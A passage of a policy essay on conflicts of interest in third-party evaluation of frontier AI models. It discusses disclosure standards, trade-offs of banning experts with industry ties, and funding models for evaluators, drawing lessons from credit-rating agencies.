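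Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the policy medical journals use is about one page, and that almost none of AEF-1's 39 references are to the older research on conflicts of interest. The length matters little, since AEF-1 also covers access and transparency, but the missing research is a more serious problem because medical journals had already found and closed some of these gaps.

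The obvious defence of AEF-1 is its general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and METR's disclosure of its evaluator's job talks with Anthropic shows that this duty can work. But it did not lead to the disclosure of Tom Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. Disclosure will be inconsistent in this way if it depends on each evaluator's judgement. The Forum could fix most of the problem by extending its question to jobs held in the past four years and jobs under discussion. Bak-Coleman published on 3 December 2026, so the Forum has had almost no time to reply.

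### Too few experts

Brundage and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that strictly excluding people with conflicts of interest would leave too few experts. A ban on recent employees, their relatives and anyone whose salary comes from an investor's donations might remove most of the people who know how a leading developer trains and tests its models.

Whether banning experts with ties is worth the loss of skill depends on how much bias the ban removes. Suppose, as before, that 30% of models are dangerous. An expert with ties passes 95% of the safe models and 30% of the dangerous ones. Her replacement, who has no ties but less skill, passes 80% of the safe models and 40% of the dangerous ones. After a "safe" verdict, the chance that the model is dangerous is 12% with the expert and 18% with the replacement. The ban would make a "safe" verdict more reliable only if the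 expert's ties led her to pass more than about 47% of dangerous models. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but a ban can clearly do harm even when the suspected bias is real.

The argument works against bans but much less well against disclosure. Listing Cunningham's old job would not have stopped him from working on METR's report. The heart associations' rule shows another way to use the skill of people with conflicts while limiting their influence. A former OpenAI employee could tell the team which logs to request and how to spot a misleading chart, while colleagues without that history decided what the evidence shows. This might be awkward in a team of five, but METR is several times that size.

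The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer go without outside evaluators if it has searched early and found nobody suitable, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A stricter definition of independence shrinks the pool of suitable evaluators, which makes this exception easier to use. A strict rule could therefore leave the public with no outside evaluation, unless regulators also pay to train more evaluators.

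### When the developer chooses and pays

Rules could change the most in how evaluators are paid. Anthropic concedes that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Under its arrangement with Accenture, Anthropic picks and pays its own evaluator. Company auditors and credit-rating agencies are usually chosen and paid the same way, and the rating agencies are the standard example of what can go wrong.

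A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy these grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began to charge borrowers instead, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that while only Moody's charged borrowers, it graded the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did, and that the gap disappeared once both agencies charged borrowers.

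By the 2000s, some of the credit rating agencies' best customers were banks that bundled home loans into securities. Moody's earned $887 million, or 44% of its revenue, from rating these and similar securities in 2006. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade that year were later downgraded. Bias was one cause. Another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, a mistake that an honest agency could also have made.

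A bank could show the same bundle of loans to several rating agencies, get a preliminary view from each, and pay the full fee only to those whose grades it used. The agencies didn't charge extra for a good grade, so a ban on fees tied to the result would have changed little. In June 2008 New York's attorney general got the three largest agencies to agree to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities whether or not the bank hired them. AI developers could shop around similarly, by commissioning several private evaluations and publicising the most favourable. Apollo's and the Forum's rules against outcome-based pay wouldn't prevent this, but a duty to publish, or at least list, every evaluation a developer commissions would.

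The agencies' grades were also widely used, for reasons that had little to do with neutrality. Regulators had written the grades into the rules on how much capital banks must hold, so investors needed highly graded securities whether or not they believed the grades. When a law rewards a favourable verdict, the buyer has less reason to care whether the verdict is true. Illinois's compulsory audits and Connecticut's evidentiary benefit could both have this effect on AI evaluation.

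### Donations, a common fund or taxes

Philanthropy has paid for much of the field so far, and it lets evaluators work without being paid by developers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it "unpredictable and insufficient". Donors also often have stakes in the developers, because fortunes made in AI are a natural source of money for AI safety. Transluce's accounts show that it would lose about a third of its income, at 2025 levels, if Anthropic's employees stopped giving. Still, its donors gave without restrictions and don't hire it for each job, so they probably put less pressure on it than a customer would.

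Under the same proposal, the leading developers would pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund, so that no evaluator depended on one developer's goodwill. The Frontier Model Forum would bring in the fund's founding members and initial capital. But the Forum belongs to the developers, who share an interest in having their products found safe and in keeping regulation light. If the Forum also chose the evaluators, the industry would be choosing and paying its own evaluators, as individual companies do now.

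The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to solve this by having developers pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Their fees would go to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. This is closer to the Gujarat reform than any other AI proposal is, though it would probably also need something like the Gujarat backchecks.

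The fees would be opt-in, which looks like the weakest part of the plan. Developers that expected a bad report could stay out, so those that joined would tend to have the least to hide. Assignment also achieves little when there are few evaluators to assign. If four organisations can test a model for sabotage and three of them employ its developer's former staff, the clearinghouse has only one without that conflict to choose. The federation anticipates this problem and wants the fees to support new auditing firms.

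Congress has considered assigned evaluators before. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board, rather than the banks, pick the agencies that rated complicated securities. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up such a system. AI developers would probably resist assigned evaluators at least as hard as the financial industry did, because the evaluators would see trade secrets as well as financial secrets.

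Taxpayers could pay for everything, as they do for UK AISI and CAISI. This removes the developer's money but gives ministers control of the budget. A compulsory levy, with a body outside both the industry and the White House assigning the work, seems the best of these arrangements in theory, but it is the one that no country has tried for AI.

### Federal proposals

The federation's plan is a think tank memo, not a bill. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so Congress should have them oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing themselves. That reasoning is only partly convincing, because a president who can pressure an agency that tests models can also pressure a clearinghouse that decides who tests them. The head of a clearinghouse might not last any longer than Collin Burns did at CAISI. Spreading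 the tests among private firms would at least make it harder to change the results afterwards.

The main reference point in Congress is a bill called the Frontier Act. A draft that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn varied from it, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Overriding state law could matter more to evaluators than any particular clause on conflicts of interest, because a federal law could, depending on its wording, displace the audits in Illinois and the pilot in Connecticut before anyone had learned from them. If the draft had become law, Anthropic would also have helped write the rules for its own examiners, though companies often draft bills and legislators can change them.

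The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys these efforts alongside others from states, the executive branch and industry. It warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very hard to build. Rules on conflicts of interest cannot help with that, and a law could easily produce evaluators who have no financial conflicts but use poor tests.

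### What rules can reach

Of the six grounds for doubting an evaluator, shareholdings are the easiest to regulate because they can be counted and sold. Rules can also deal with most payment problems if they cover who chooses the evaluator as well as who pays. Personal ties are harder to regulate. A rule can list spouses and siblings and set a waiting period for job moves, but friendships may matter more than marriages in a field this small, and few people would want a register of evaluators' friends.

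Rules that evaluators write for themselves mostly can't fix their dependence on developers for access, since the developer controls it. The problem is also lasting. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay in Fathom's newsletter, points out that evaluators have to keep testing because a system that passed last month may behave differently today, and that the access they get shapes their whole method. The Forum's letter proposes protection against retaliation, but a developer can politely end the relationship and give another reason. Only a legal right to test, like the audit of platforms under Article 37, would remove the dependence.

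A rule cannot sensibly ban a shared outlook, because requiring evaluators to have no opinion about AI catastrophe would exclude nearly everyone who has thought about it. The Forum recommends a better approach in its letter, which is for developers to bring in several organisations with different viewpoints and encourage them to publish their disagreements. However, the developers would choose the organisations, and they might not pick any that disagree very much. As for state interests, the rules examined here bind private evaluators, and a government that wants a particular answer can change its own institute's rules.

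No study shows that rules of this kind make anyone more likely to accept an evaluator's findings. AEF-1 is a year old, and its early users, METR, Transluce and SecureBio, already had good reputations. Anthropic and OpenAI were working with METR long before the standard existed, so their continued cooperation is weak evidence of its effect. The example of the ratings agencies suggests that a law can lead people to use findings they don't trust. Disclosure may also reduce trust in an evaluator in the short run, since it gives critics like Bak-Coleman something to quote.
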